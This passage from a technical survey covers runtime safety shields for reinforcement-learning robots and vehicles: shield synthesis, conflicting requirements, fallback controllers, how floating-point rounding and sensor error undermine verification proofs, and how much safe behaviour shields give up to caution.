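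The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in W. At distance 6 and speed 3, it allows only braking, but at speed 2 it also allows the car to hold its speed. No correct shield for this model could allow more, because the program removes a state only when every action there might eventually lead to a crash.

The model needs to include only what matters for safety, which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues give as one reason why synthesising a shield usually takes less computation than verifying the whole system. The game still grows with every variable, as a verifier's grid does. If the car could also steer, adding six sideways positions and six headings would turn the 24 states into 864.

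### From cells to continuous motion

Real distances and speeds are continuous, so each grid cell stands for infinitely many states. The game must include a move from one cell to another if *any* state in the first can reach the second. Suppose a car advances 0.4 cell widths per step. A car near the front edge of its cell crosses into the next one, so the environment may choose that move. The game doesn't record where in the cell the car is, so the environment may choose the same move again at the next step. In the game, the car can therefore advance a whole cell per step, two and a half times its true speed. Leaving this move out would make the shield unsound for cars near the edge.

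*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* describes an extreme case in which a system circles a round obstacle and never hits it. On a grid of 16 square cells, the program removes the cells that overlap the obstacle. Some states in the outer cells lead to those cells, so the program removes the outer cells too. No cell is left, although every state outside the obstacle is safe.

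Smaller cells could solve this but would make the game larger. With the polar coordinates described earlier, the path runs along the grid, so no outer cell leads to the obstacle and the program removes nothing after the start. The program finds the moves in polar coordinates by converting each cell back to the original coordinates, applying the known motion and converting the result to polar coordinates. The paper proves that the shield is sound for the original system.

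For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues later combined energy coordinates with exact merging. Their tool computed a shield with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds and could merge the cells into 79 regions, compared with 2,972 in ordinary coordinates.

### When requirements conflict

A set of requirements is realizable if the shield can always find an action that satisfies all of them, whatever inputs arrive. Requirements that are easy to meet individually may still conflict with each other.

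In the earlier example from Rodríguez and colleagues, the integer output y had to be above 9 one step after the input x was below 10, and at most x whenever x was 10 or more. These requirements are realizable, since y = 10 always satisfies them. Suppose we change the second requirement so that y must be below x. If x is 5 and then 10, the shield would have to output an integer above 9 and below 10, which doesn't exist. If y could be a fraction, 9.5 would work.

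A program can't try all integers, so Rodríguez and colleagues group the inputs by which combinations of comparisons the output can make true. In the original example, the groups are x up to 8, x equal to 9, and x of 10 or more. When x is 9, every y is either above 9 or at most x, but when x is smaller, y can also be above x but no higher than 9, which gives the shield one more option. This grouping turns the infinite game into a finite one with true-or-false moves, which is realizable exactly when the original is. The method works for any kind of arithmetic in which a solver can always decide the questions that the grouping raises.

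At run time, the shield determines the group, makes its move in the finite game and calls the solver for a matching number. The finite game takes at most about two microseconds per step, so nearly all of the 0.157 milliseconds per output goes into finding the number.

Engineers can also choose how much of the finite game to solve. A single winning strategy is faster to compute than the set of all winning moves, but a shield built on it replaces safe outputs that differ from the strategy. Leaving out groups can also make the shield reject allowed outputs. For example, if the program treats x = 0 like x = 9, the shield stays correct but may reject y = 2, which was allowed.

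### A robot that runs out of options

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues show how easily a conflict between requirements can escape testing. Their simulated robot has 23 laser beams and chooses how far to turn and drive. One requirement forbids turning right if any beam measures a distance below its threshold. Another forbids driving farther than the free space ahead.

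With these requirements alone, the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out, so the team also forbade it from repeating a recent action in the same place. The shield stores a number of past positions and actions, and groups the possible actions to decide what counts as a repetition. In a tight corner, only a few actions avoid a collision, and the new rule can forbid them one after another until none is left.

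The table shows in how many of 500 test episodes the shield ran out of permitted actions.

| Past steps remembered | 3 action groups | 5 action groups | 30 action groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The setting with 100 steps and 30 groups never failed in 500 test episodes, but the formal check found it unrealizable. The formal result makes sense because a robot that stays in one place can use up 30 groups within 100 steps. The test result is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

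The check might never finish if the robot's motion is described by a formula that computes each position exactly from the previous one, because such a formula can require unlimited memory. Kim and colleagues instead use a finite number of regions and a limited time window. Under their formula, if an action takes the robot into a region, the robot is in that region at the next step. They prove that the check always finishes when the current state and the action fully determine the next values of the relevant variables. Obstacles that move unpredictably would break this assumption.

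Without a shield, four normal policies collided in 1 to 4 percent of runs, and a fifth, which received no laser data, collided in 78 percent. The collision requirements reduced all five rates to zero. With the repetition rule added, the policy without laser data collided in about 1 percent of runs, because the shield's own laser beams can miss an obstacle.

In the largest multi-agent test, four agents crossed an arena, and their collision rates fell from 34–47 percent to zero. Kim and colleagues publish no synthesis or per-step times, and in their comparison with other methods they mark real-time use as a requirement their own method does not meet.

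If the check fails, somebody has to decide which requirement to relax. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses this problem for shields that work with numbers.

### Dividing the work among several shields

Four cars with 24 states each have 24⁴ = 331,776 joint states, so a single shield for a whole fleet quickly becomes impractical. Compositional shielding gives each car its own shield and an assumption about the others. Suppose the four cars drive in a queue and each shield assumes that the car ahead never reverses, which holds because none of the cars can. In the worst case, the car ahead stands still like a wall, so the 24-state shield from above works for every car.

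Such assumptions must not be circular. If two robots meet at a narrow door and each robot's shield relies on the other robot waiting, both assumptions can fail at once. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) applies the compositional approach to teams of learning agents, and *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases it on contracts.

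Engineers can also divide a single agent's surroundings and build a shield for each part. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the agent doesn't know exactly where it is, so it keeps a list of possible states. If these lie in two quarters of the map, the agent consults the shield for each quarter and takes only actions that both allow. On one small obstacle task, dividing the model reduced it from 37 states to 26 but increased the computing time from one second to two, so any time savings would have to come on larger models. Engineers must also make sure that the shields always agree on at least one action, because the agent is stuck if one allows only left and the other only right.

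### Limits on speed, braking and jerk

A car can sometimes avoid a wall only by braking hard enough to injure its passengers. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents shields that limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as well as position.

On a grid, these quantities can be calculated from successive positions. A car at positions 0, 3 and 5 has slowed from a speed of 3 to 2, which is an acceleration of −1. Checking a limit on acceleration takes three positions, and checking a limit on jerk takes four. In general, a limit of order k takes k + 1 positions, counting speed as order 1. The shield has to remember only k of them, because the proposed action determines the last. Cano and colleagues prove that less memory isn't always enough, using a game in which the right action depends on something that happened exactly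 k steps earlier.

The game must now cover histories instead of single states. The paper's largest solved example has about 65,000 positions and limits up to order 4, so there could be around 10¹⁹ histories of four positions. Most of these cannot occur, because a vehicle can reach only nearby positions in one step. The program also applies the limits one order at a time. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit. At each stage, it discards histories from which the vehicle can no longer win.

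This discarded about 90 percent of the candidates at the higher orders, and the program finished in 24.3 seconds. Applying all the limits at once took more than the permitted 60 seconds. With a faster vehicle and looser limits on the same grid, the early stages discarded nothing and every method ran out of time.

### Falling back on a controller that works

Engineers often have a simple controller that can return the system to normal from some states. Instead of solving the game, they can compute that controller's region of attraction, the states from which it brings the system to a target set. A shield can use the computed region only if the system also stays safe on the way and the region is an under-approximation of the true one.

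The shield then works like the one for the model racing car in the previous section, with the region of attraction in place of the certified region.

At every step, Goodall and Belardinelli use their learned model to predict whether the backup controller could return the system to a known invariant set within N steps, rather than computing the region in advance. Each prediction has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1 percent, each step can carry a risk of only 0.001 percent. A larger N lets the policy act in more states but increases the computation roughly in proportion. The method assumes that engineers already have a linear backup controller and its invariant set.

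Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compute most of the region offline. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a path. The analysis tracks two state variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. They first find a small ellipse of states from which the fallback controller provably converges to the path. They then divide the state space into boxes and follow each box forward in time for up to 3.5 seconds. They add a box to the region if all its states are guaranteed to reach the ellipse while staying within 1 m of the path.

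Jäger and colleagues repeat this for different ranges of path curvature. On the road, the robot keeps to states that are recoverable for the curvatures it may meet during recovery. It can therefore leave the policy in control for longer on gentle bends than if it always prepared for the sharpest one. The robot also has two fallback controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one may take over once the robot enters that controller's region. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50 available.

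In 4,000 simulated runs in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. The model leaves out effects such as wheel slip, and the physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 m when the shield predicted only one step ahead. When the shield predicted 15 steps ahead, the robot stayed within 0.68 m in all 70 interventions. The longer prediction is a margin found by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover it. Predicting 12 steps ahead, the shield also kept a neural policy within 0.42 m of the path in three runs on an urban track.

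### Improving the fallback during training

A simple fallback controller may be much worse at the task than the policy it protects. REVEL, a training method that Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, developed, improves the two in turn. The fallback is a piecewise linear policy, which divides the state space into regions and uses a linear rule in each. Engineers write the first one by hand, and it can be as simple as never moving. REVEL then repeats these steps:

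1. Train a neural network to imitate the current fallback.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning with the shield on. The network's action goes through only if every state it could lead to lies in the fallback's proven invariant set.
3. Construct a new piecewise linear policy that imitates the improved combination, prove it safe, and use it as the next fallback.

The proof in the third step does not involve the network. Anderson and colleagues report that state-of-the-art tools failed to verify even one network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Verifiers have become much faster since 2020, but training calls the verifier repeatedly, so even a few minutes per proof would add up.

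In tests on ten control tasks, REVEL outperformed a version with a fixed fallback on four. Two learning methods without worst-case guarantees each violated the safety requirements during training on eight of the ten tasks. REVEL's guarantee depends on a model of the environment's worst possible behaviour, written by hand for each task. The model replaces curves such as the sine function with straight upper and lower bounds.

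Improving the fallback is slow, taking an average of 87 percent of the training time on eight of the tasks. The following table compares this with the time the other methods need to prepare a shield.

| Method | Main assumption | Largest test | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed grid (*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*) | Coordinates that suit the motion | Satellite, 27,300 cells | 10 s |
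| Logic with numbers (Rodríguez and colleagues) | Arithmetic that a solver can decide | 13 specifications | not published |
| Realizable navigation shield (Kim and colleagues) | Next relevant values follow from state and action | Robot with 23 laser beams; four agents | not published |
| Higher-order limits (Cano and colleagues) | Finite grid and bounded disturbances | About 65,000 positions, order 4 | 24.3 s |
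| Fallback with region of attraction (Jäger and colleagues) | Accurate motion model and known path curvature | Physical robot, two state variables | About 100 min per controller |
| REVEL (Anderson and colleagues) | Hand-written worst-case model | Ten control tasks | 56 s to 7.7 h for fallback updates |

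## Rounding, sensor and model errors between the proof and the machine

The proofs described so far assume that the policy calculates with exact numbers, the sensors report true values, and the machine moves exactly as its model predicts. No real robot meets these conditions. The errors are usually small, but they can leave the shield off when the robot needs it, or make the shield approve an action that leads to a crash.

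### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Double precision, the 64-bit number format, has no number between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ under the usual rounding rule. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums, and the order in which terms are added depends on the processor and the software. A graphics processor splits each sum among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. *TAO* (2025) notes that the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or even in repeated runs on one graphics processor.

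Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce on the machine where it runs. A verifier can account for its own rounding and still lack practical soundness, because the machine performs a different calculation from the one the verifier analysed.

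Rounding can break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1) always increases with x, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision (32 bits) it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.000003.

### How often rounding defeats a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to systematically attack verified networks through rounding error. They darkened images until a complete verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's classification. They then searched for small changes that would alter it because of rounding, and found some even though the verifier had ruled them out. They needed a separate search for each way of running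 the network, because each rounds differently.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on four image classifiers with planted behaviour designed to appear only under certain kinds of arithmetic. All ten configurations detected it in one network, four detected it in another, and none detected it in the other two. One of those two never showed its planted behaviour in any of the eight computing environments the team tried. Because the team built the networks to mislead verifiers, the results are a warning about policies from untrusted sources, but they do not show how often rounding matters in honestly trained ones.

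The evidence on ordinary networks is more reassuring. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked three normally trained image classifiers that a certifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic. For image changes of the usual size, his search found no counterexample to the certificates for test images. It found failures around specially constructed images, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he altered the weights to amplify rounding, the same certifier issued false certificates for at least 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three networks.

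Manino and colleagues found similar evidence for control networks. They translated competition benchmarks into C code and replayed the counterexamples that verifiers had found assuming exact arithmetic. In 206 of 208 cases, a counterexample still worked. Replaying counterexamples doesn't test proofs, but the result suggests that rounding seldom changes the answer. If engineers train their own policy and run it in at least single precision, rounding is probably one of their smaller problems.

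### Leaving room for rounding

The easiest remedy is to verify a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. We can estimate the margin for a Particle World policy, which has eight inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers of 16 units. We assume that the absolute values of the weights into each unit, including its constant term, add up to at most 4. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

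1. A unit in the first hidden layer adds eight products and a constant, so each term goes through at most nine roundings. The error is at most 9 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 4, or about 0.000002.
2. The second hidden layer can multiply this error by 4. Its own terms add up to at most 16 and go through at most 17 roundings each, which brings the total to about 0.000025.
3. The output layer does the same with terms that add up to at most 64, for a total of about 0.00016.

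This bound holds for every order of addition. The agent moves by 0.055 times its highest output, so rounding changes a step by less than 0.00001. Rounding can shift two outputs in opposite directions, so the verifier should also count a violation whenever a forbidden action's output is within 0.0004 of the highest output. In double precision, the same calculation gives an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In half precision (16 bits), it gives 1.3, which is larger than most outputs and makes the margin useless.

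Leaving a margin for rounding error slightly reduces the certified volume. If the toy policy's step must stay 0.001 short of the free distance, the safe share of its input square falls from 75 to about 74.5 percent. Engineers have to calculate the margin from the network's actual weights, because very large weights can cause rounding errors that exceed any margin chosen in advance.

Fixed-point arithmetic represents fractions as whole multiples of a small step. Adding these multiples is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Szász and colleagues regard fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which store their values in a few bits. But the numbers are coarser: with steps of 1/256, rounding the toy policy's two products can change its output by up to 0.004, and a margin of that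 size would lose about two percentage points of the square. Engineers also have to convert the policy and check that it still works.

Another option is to keep ordinary floating-point numbers and fix the order of every operation. Szász and colleagues prove that simple range arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. Fixing the order means fewer operations can run in parallel, but the slowdown hardly matters for a policy with 450 multiplications. However, a new processor, compiler or software library may change the order, and then the proof no longer applies.

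Rounding is less of a concern for the map that switches the shield on and off. A lookup in a list of boxes is exact because it only compares stored readings with stored thresholds, which involves no rounding. Trees with tilted cuts calculate weighted sums such as g − 2d, which can introduce rounding error, so their thresholds also need a small margin.

### Certifying the rounded network

Murray's own certifier includes rounding in the guarantee. It starts from a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change with the input. An input passes if the winning output leads by more than the sum of the largest change possible within the permitted distance and a bound on the rounding error at every input within that distance. The table shows the share of test inputs that pass when the network runs in single precision. In the last column, the certifier also uses measurements from a double-precision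 run of the same network.

| Task | Inputs | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small colour photos | 3,072 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data | 28 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

Including rounding did not reduce the share of inputs that passed in double precision, but in half precision no input passed. The physics task is closest to a robot policy in its number of inputs. Its pass rate fell by 5.9 percentage points with layers of 1,024 units but only 0.4 with layers of 128, so a policy with 16 or 32 units per layer should lose very little. Each check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of one input, so it can't directly certify the larger boxes of a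 map.

Some general verifiers also account for rounding errors in their bounds. Murray found that one of these verifiers, ERAN, in single-precision mode, verified 90 percent of the test images for a digit classifier but at most 0.02 percent for each of four other image classifiers. He also reports that FMIPVerify, which encodes rounding as an optimisation problem, has been tested only on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

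Software verifiers analyse the policy's C code bit by bit. Manino and colleagues gave eight of them 912 tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time each. On average, the tools answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. Of the 296 tasks with reinforcement-learning networks, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. CBMC made 121 mistakes, all on other tasks and all false alarms, which would only keep a shield on unnecessarily. PeSCo made the dangerous kind of mistake by declaring ten unsafe programs safe.

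These networks had two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, so a Particle World policy might be feasible to verify. But on one set of test networks, ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that made no mistakes, completed proofs only for layers of four units. For larger layers, it found some counterexamples and otherwise ran out of time.

### Proofs that a small program can check

The verifier can also be wrong because of programming errors or its own rounding, as the false proofs in the 2025 competition showed. Proving a large verifier correct is impractical, but it can output each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

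A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer needs a longer argument. For the toy policy with d ≥ 0.5, where the unwanted outcome is a step y > d, the proof has one branch for each state of the second ReLU unit:

- **Inactive (g ≤ d).** Here y = 0.9g, so the unwanted outcome requires 0.9g > d. Multiplying g ≤ d by 0.9 gives 0.9g ≤ 0.9d, which is less than d.
- **Active (g > d).** Here y = 0.1g + 0.8d, so the unwanted outcome requires 0.1g > 0.2d. Multiplying g ≤ 1 by 0.1 and d ≥ 0.5 by 0.2 gives 0.1g ≤ 0.1 ≤ 0.2d.

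The verifier needs to record only the two branches and the multipliers 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. A checker confirms that the branches cover every case and repeats the multiplications. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the conditions in a branch contradict each other. Finding them can take a long search, but *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check them grows linearly with the size of the constraints.

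*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou, the verifier that Corsi and colleagues use for their map. If rounding makes Marabou return UNSAT wrongly, the proof check fails and the user gets a warning. The safe response for a map is to leave that box uncertified.

Recording the proofs takes a lot of memory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, and 57 ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. They then discarded intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use. On six benchmarks, their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and added 7 to 20 percent to the running time. A simpler variant never ran out of memory on ACAS Xu and solved 151 queries instead of 123, though the other 29 reached the five-hour limit. α,β-CROWN solves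 its 186 ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes each, but without recording such a proof.

Small robot policies are much easier to verify. Isac and colleagues obtained answers to all 2,340 queries about navigation networks with nine inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units. Checking a proof took 0.3 seconds on average, and 0.1 seconds after minimisation.

Marabou's built-in checker still uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement that calculates with exact numbers and is written in a language in which the program can also be proved correct. On 90 queries from Mapless Navigation, it took 106 seconds per proof on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the built-in checker. At that rate, checking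 a map with 60,000 certified boxes would take 74 days on one processor, or 11 hours on the 160 that Corsi and colleagues used. That is acceptable for a policy that rarely changes. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowness to data structures chosen to make the program easier to prove correct. They have proved the central multiplication step correct, but not yet the whole program.

Even a checked proof describes an ideal network, as Isac and colleagues acknowledge, so the deployed policy also needs a margin for rounding error. Errors can also enter when engineers combine a network proof with a proof about the machine's motion. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how the theorem prover Imandra accepts results from a network verifier as axioms. If one of these results is wrong, the final theorem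 about the machine may be wrong too, and Imandra will not detect the error. Importing the network proof itself so that Imandra can check it is still future work.

### Sensor errors

Rounding errors in a small policy are around a millionth of the input range, while a distance sensor may easily be off by half a percent. If each reading can be off by up to e in either direction, the true state lies in a box with sides of length 2e around the reading. If the map was built assuming perfect readings, the shield can stay off only where the whole box is certified.

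With e = 0.005, an isolated certified box with sides of 0.1 loses 0.005 at each end of every side, so it keeps 0.9^d of its volume, where d is the number of inputs. This is 81 percent in two dimensions, 43 percent in eight and 10 percent in 22. Neighbouring certified boxes lose less, because an error box may extend from one into the next. A certified block with sides of 1 would keep 92 percent in eight dimensions and 80 percent in 22.

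Shrinking the region is not always enough, because the policy chooses its action from the sensor reading, but the robot executes it in the true state. Suppose the toy policy's sensor reports a free distance of 0.52 and the goal is at distance 1. Every state in the error box is certified, and the policy chooses a step of 0.516. If the true free distance is 0.515, the robot hits the obstacle.

The verifier should therefore check the action for each reading against every true state that could have produced it. For the toy policy, the property becomes y ≤ d − e, where d is the reported distance. The policy satisfies this where g ≤ 2d − 10e, apart from a tiny corner near zero. With e = 0.005, the safe share of the square falls from 75 to about 72.5 percent. A map built from this stricter property needs no further shrinking. The shield must also compare the proposed step with d − e.

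Measured losses can be larger. In Geng and colleagues' pendulum experiment, sensor noise reduced the verified share of safe starting states from 79 to 53 percent.

### Obstacles between the laser beams

Allowing for measurement error doesn't help when no sensor beam hits the obstacle. In the version of Mapless Navigation that Corsi and colleagues used to test their map, the robot has seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart. An obstacle half a metre wide can fit between two beams one metre ahead of the robot. At 20 centimetres, the gap is about 11 centimetres wide.

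The shield uses the same beams as the policy, so keeping it on permanently would not detect obstacles that the beams miss. Detecting every obstacle at least 10 centimetres wide at one metre would require beams no more than 5.7 degrees apart. Covering the same half circle would then take 33 beams instead of seven and raise the policy's inputs from nine to 35. The earlier estimates for 22 inputs show that a fine map of a 35-input space is infeasible.

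Giving the extra beams only to a separate stopping rule would be more practical. The policy and its map could keep their nine inputs, and the robot would stop whenever any beam detected something within the robot's stopping distance.

### Late commands and weak brakes

A robot acts on old measurements because its sensors, policy, shield and motors all take time, and it keeps moving while they work. The car from the earlier sections drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². Under ideal conditions, the shield does not need to intervene while the car holds its speed at least 11 m from the wall. The table shows how this distance grows as the assumptions weaken.

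| Conditions | Shortest reported distance at which the shield can stay off |
|---|---|
| Exact sensors, no delay, brakes as modelled | 11.0 m |
| Distance may err by 0.5 m and speed by 0.2 m/s | 11.9 m |
| Commands take effect 0.2 s late | 13.0 m |
| Brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | 13.5 m |
| All three problems together | 16.6 m |

Designers who leave out one of these allowances can lose the guarantee completely. In the earlier example, the shield turned on at 10.5 m and stopped the car half a metre from the wall. If the brakes could slow the car at only 4 m/s², the shield would still turn on at 10.5 m, but the car would hit the wall at 4 m/s.

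To handle delay in general, the shield has to check each command in the state where it will take effect. That state depends on commands already sent but not yet applied, so the game that the shield has to solve must include them. The grid car from the previous section has 24 states and two actions. A two-step delay adds two pending actions, each with two possible values, which raises the number of states to 96.

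The allowance must cover the longest possible delay, including the shield's own computing time. The shields of Rodríguez and colleagues are fast on average, but an occasional solver call could still be slow. The machine needs a safe default command for that case, such as continuing to brake.

Verification-guided shielding also requires knowledge of how the machine moves, which Corsi and colleagues list as a limitation. The model for Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot left out wheel slip, and the robot strayed up to 11.4 m from its path despite a proof that it would stay within 1 m. A longer prediction solved the problem but might not be enough on a different surface.

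### When several states fit the readings

Sometimes the sensor readings fit several quite different machine states. The shield then needs a list of those states, as in the divided map of the previous section, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

Suppose the grid car is six cells from the wall, its speedometer has failed, and its speed is either 1 or 2. It holds its speed for one step, and the slippery road may carry it one cell further than intended. Ending up at distance 5 would mean its speed is 1, and distance 3 would mean it is 2, but distance 4 fits both. Holding the speed at distance 4 is safe at speed 1 but leads to a crash at speed 2, so the shield must brake. If the true speed is 1, braking is unnecessary, but the shield cannot distinguish the two cases.

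The map must also account for every state on the list, so the shield can stay off only if the policy's action is safe in all of them. Keeping such lists can take a lot of computation. The grid car's 24 states form 2²⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, although most can never occur. The designer also has to make sure the listed states always share a safe action, such as braking.

### Monitoring the model's assumptions

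A robot can check some of these assumptions while it runs. At every step, a monitor can test whether each reading lies in the range that the verifier analysed and whether the last measurement is recent enough. It can also use the model to predict the set of possible next states and raise an alarm if the next reading falls outside that set. Readings can leave the verified range, as they did in the highway simulator of Prebet and colleagues. For networks that process images, the monitor of Cheng and colleagues applies the same kind of check to values inside the network.

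Detection may come too late. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, its speed falls by 0.4 m/s per step instead of 0.5. Two speed readings can each be off by 0.2 m/s, so the monitor can't attribute a discrepancy to the brakes until it exceeds 0.4 m/s. This takes five steps if the readings are accurate and nine in the worst case. By then the car has covered between 4.5 and 7.4 of its 10.5 metres. It is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm cannot prevent the crash.

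The monitor would have to detect weak brakes during ordinary driving, when the car brakes for other reasons and still has room to spare. The shield could then use 4 m/s² in its calculations and intervene earlier. Neither this monitor nor any other check based on the same readings can reveal a hazard that the sensors miss, such as an obstacle between two beams.

Turning on the shield is the right response to an alarm only if the shield does not depend on the failed assumption. The shield can take over when an input leaves the verified range but the shield's model still holds. If the model of the brakes is wrong, the shield's calculations are wrong too, and the machine needs a fallback that works under weaker assumptions. This fallback must start early enough to work even after the unexpected movement that triggered the alarm, so the car has to reserve extra distance for a failure that may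 never happen.

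## How much safe behaviour is lost to caution

Reserve distances, sensor margins and undecided boxes all make a machine treat some safe situations as dangerous. Some of this caution is unavoidable. Checking whether a box of inputs contains a violation is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no program can answer correctly for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. A sound program that runs out of time has to leave the box uncertified, even if the box is safe.

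### From 75 to 43 percent

The toy policy's step fits within the free distance whenever g ≤ 2d, which is true in 75 percent of its input square. Suppose the distance sensor can be off by up to 0.005, engineers divide the square into 1,024 boxes, and the verifier uses only range arithmetic. To keep the map short, the engineers then cover the uncertified boxes with four rectangles, one for each quarter of the range of d.

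| Source of loss | Share of the square that remains |
|---|---|
| None (all safe inputs) | 75.0% |
| Margin for sensor error | 72.5% |
| Smallest box size | 70.3% |
| Loose bounds | 53.9% |
| Merged boxes | 43.0% |

The loose bounds of range arithmetic do the most damage.

The shield determines what happens in the other 57 percent. If it compares each proposed step with the free distance, it overrides the policy only in the 27.5 percent of the square where the step might not fit. The rest of the map's caution then wastes computing time but doesn't change what the robot does. A cruder system that hands control to a fallback wherever a certificate is missing would override the policy in all 57 percent, although only 25 percent is unsafe.

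The loss also depends on which action the fallback takes. At d = 0.4 and g = 1, the policy proposes a step of 0.42. A shield could shorten this step to 0.395 and keep 94 percent of the progress, while a fallback that always stops the robot loses all of it.

### Four measures of caution

Certified volume is the share of the input space where the shield can stay off. The activation rate depends on this share and on where the robot spends its time. The override rate also depends on how often the policy proposes an action the shield rejects. Lost reward depends on how the replacement actions affect the task.

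A policy that scores well on one measure can score badly on another. In FEARL's indoor task, the policy built on SmolVLA had more certified volume than the one with the custom controller, but the shield overrode it more than nine times as often and it lost far more of its success rate.

Corsi and colleagues derive two bounds that connect these measures for FEARL. As before, the peak density is 1 if the robot visits all inputs equally often, and higher otherwise. T is the number of steps in an episode, and R is the highest possible return (total reward) for an episode.

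activation rate ≤ peak density × uncertified volume

lost return ≤ T × peak density × uncertified volume × R

The shield can change an action only outside the certified region. The second bound is the expected number of steps outside that region multiplied by the largest loss that one change could cause.

For the custom indoor controller, T is 500 and 21.1 percent of the volume is uncertified. Even at the lowest possible peak density, the permitted loss is 500 × 0.211 = 105.5 times the highest return. For Playground, where 99.4 percent of the volume is certified, the permitted loss is still three times the highest return. To limit the loss to a tenth of the highest return over 500 steps, the uncertified volume would have to be at most 0.02 percent.

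The proof also assumes that one replacement can lower the return by at most R, which can fail when returns are negative. An indoor robot that wanders for 500 steps gets about −5 in step penalties, while the best return is just under 1, so one bad replacement could lower the return by almost 6.

The activation bound reaches 100 percent, and so becomes useless, at a peak density of about 4.7. A robot that uses only half the range of three of its inputs has a peak density of at least 8. On the physical robot, the reported activation rate of 7.8 percent was below the uncertified volume of 22.9 percent, but this hardly tests the bound because nobody measured the peak density.

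Both bounds fall as the uncertified region shrinks, but shrinking it does not always raise the reward. If a better verifier certifies more boxes for the same policy, and the shield never replaced any actions there, the robot saves computation but earns the same reward. The reward improves if training makes the policy itself safer, so that it needs fewer overrides.

Counting overrides gives a better estimate of the lost return than measuring volume. Each override can reduce the return by at most the difference between the best and worst returns. The custom indoor controller had about 0.6 overrides per full-length episode, so its average loss is at most about 0.6 times that difference. This bound is far above the measured loss, but it does rule out larger losses. The SmolVLA policy had five or six overrides, so its bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is useless.

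### Tighter bounds or more boxes

In the toy example, cutting the square into 16 times as many boxes raises the share that range arithmetic certifies from 53.9 to 66.4 percent. With the original 1,024 boxes, linear bounds certify 70.3 percent, the most that boxes of this size can capture. After merging, 59.4 percent remains instead of 43 percent. With eight inputs, the same refinement would multiply the number of boxes by 65,536, so it makes sense to tighten the bounds first.

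### Training the policy to be easier to verify

Engineers can also change the network instead of the verifier. ReLU units that switch between active and inactive within a box loosen the linear bounds. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) introduced a training method that makes such units rarer, which sped up verification by a factor of 4 to 13.

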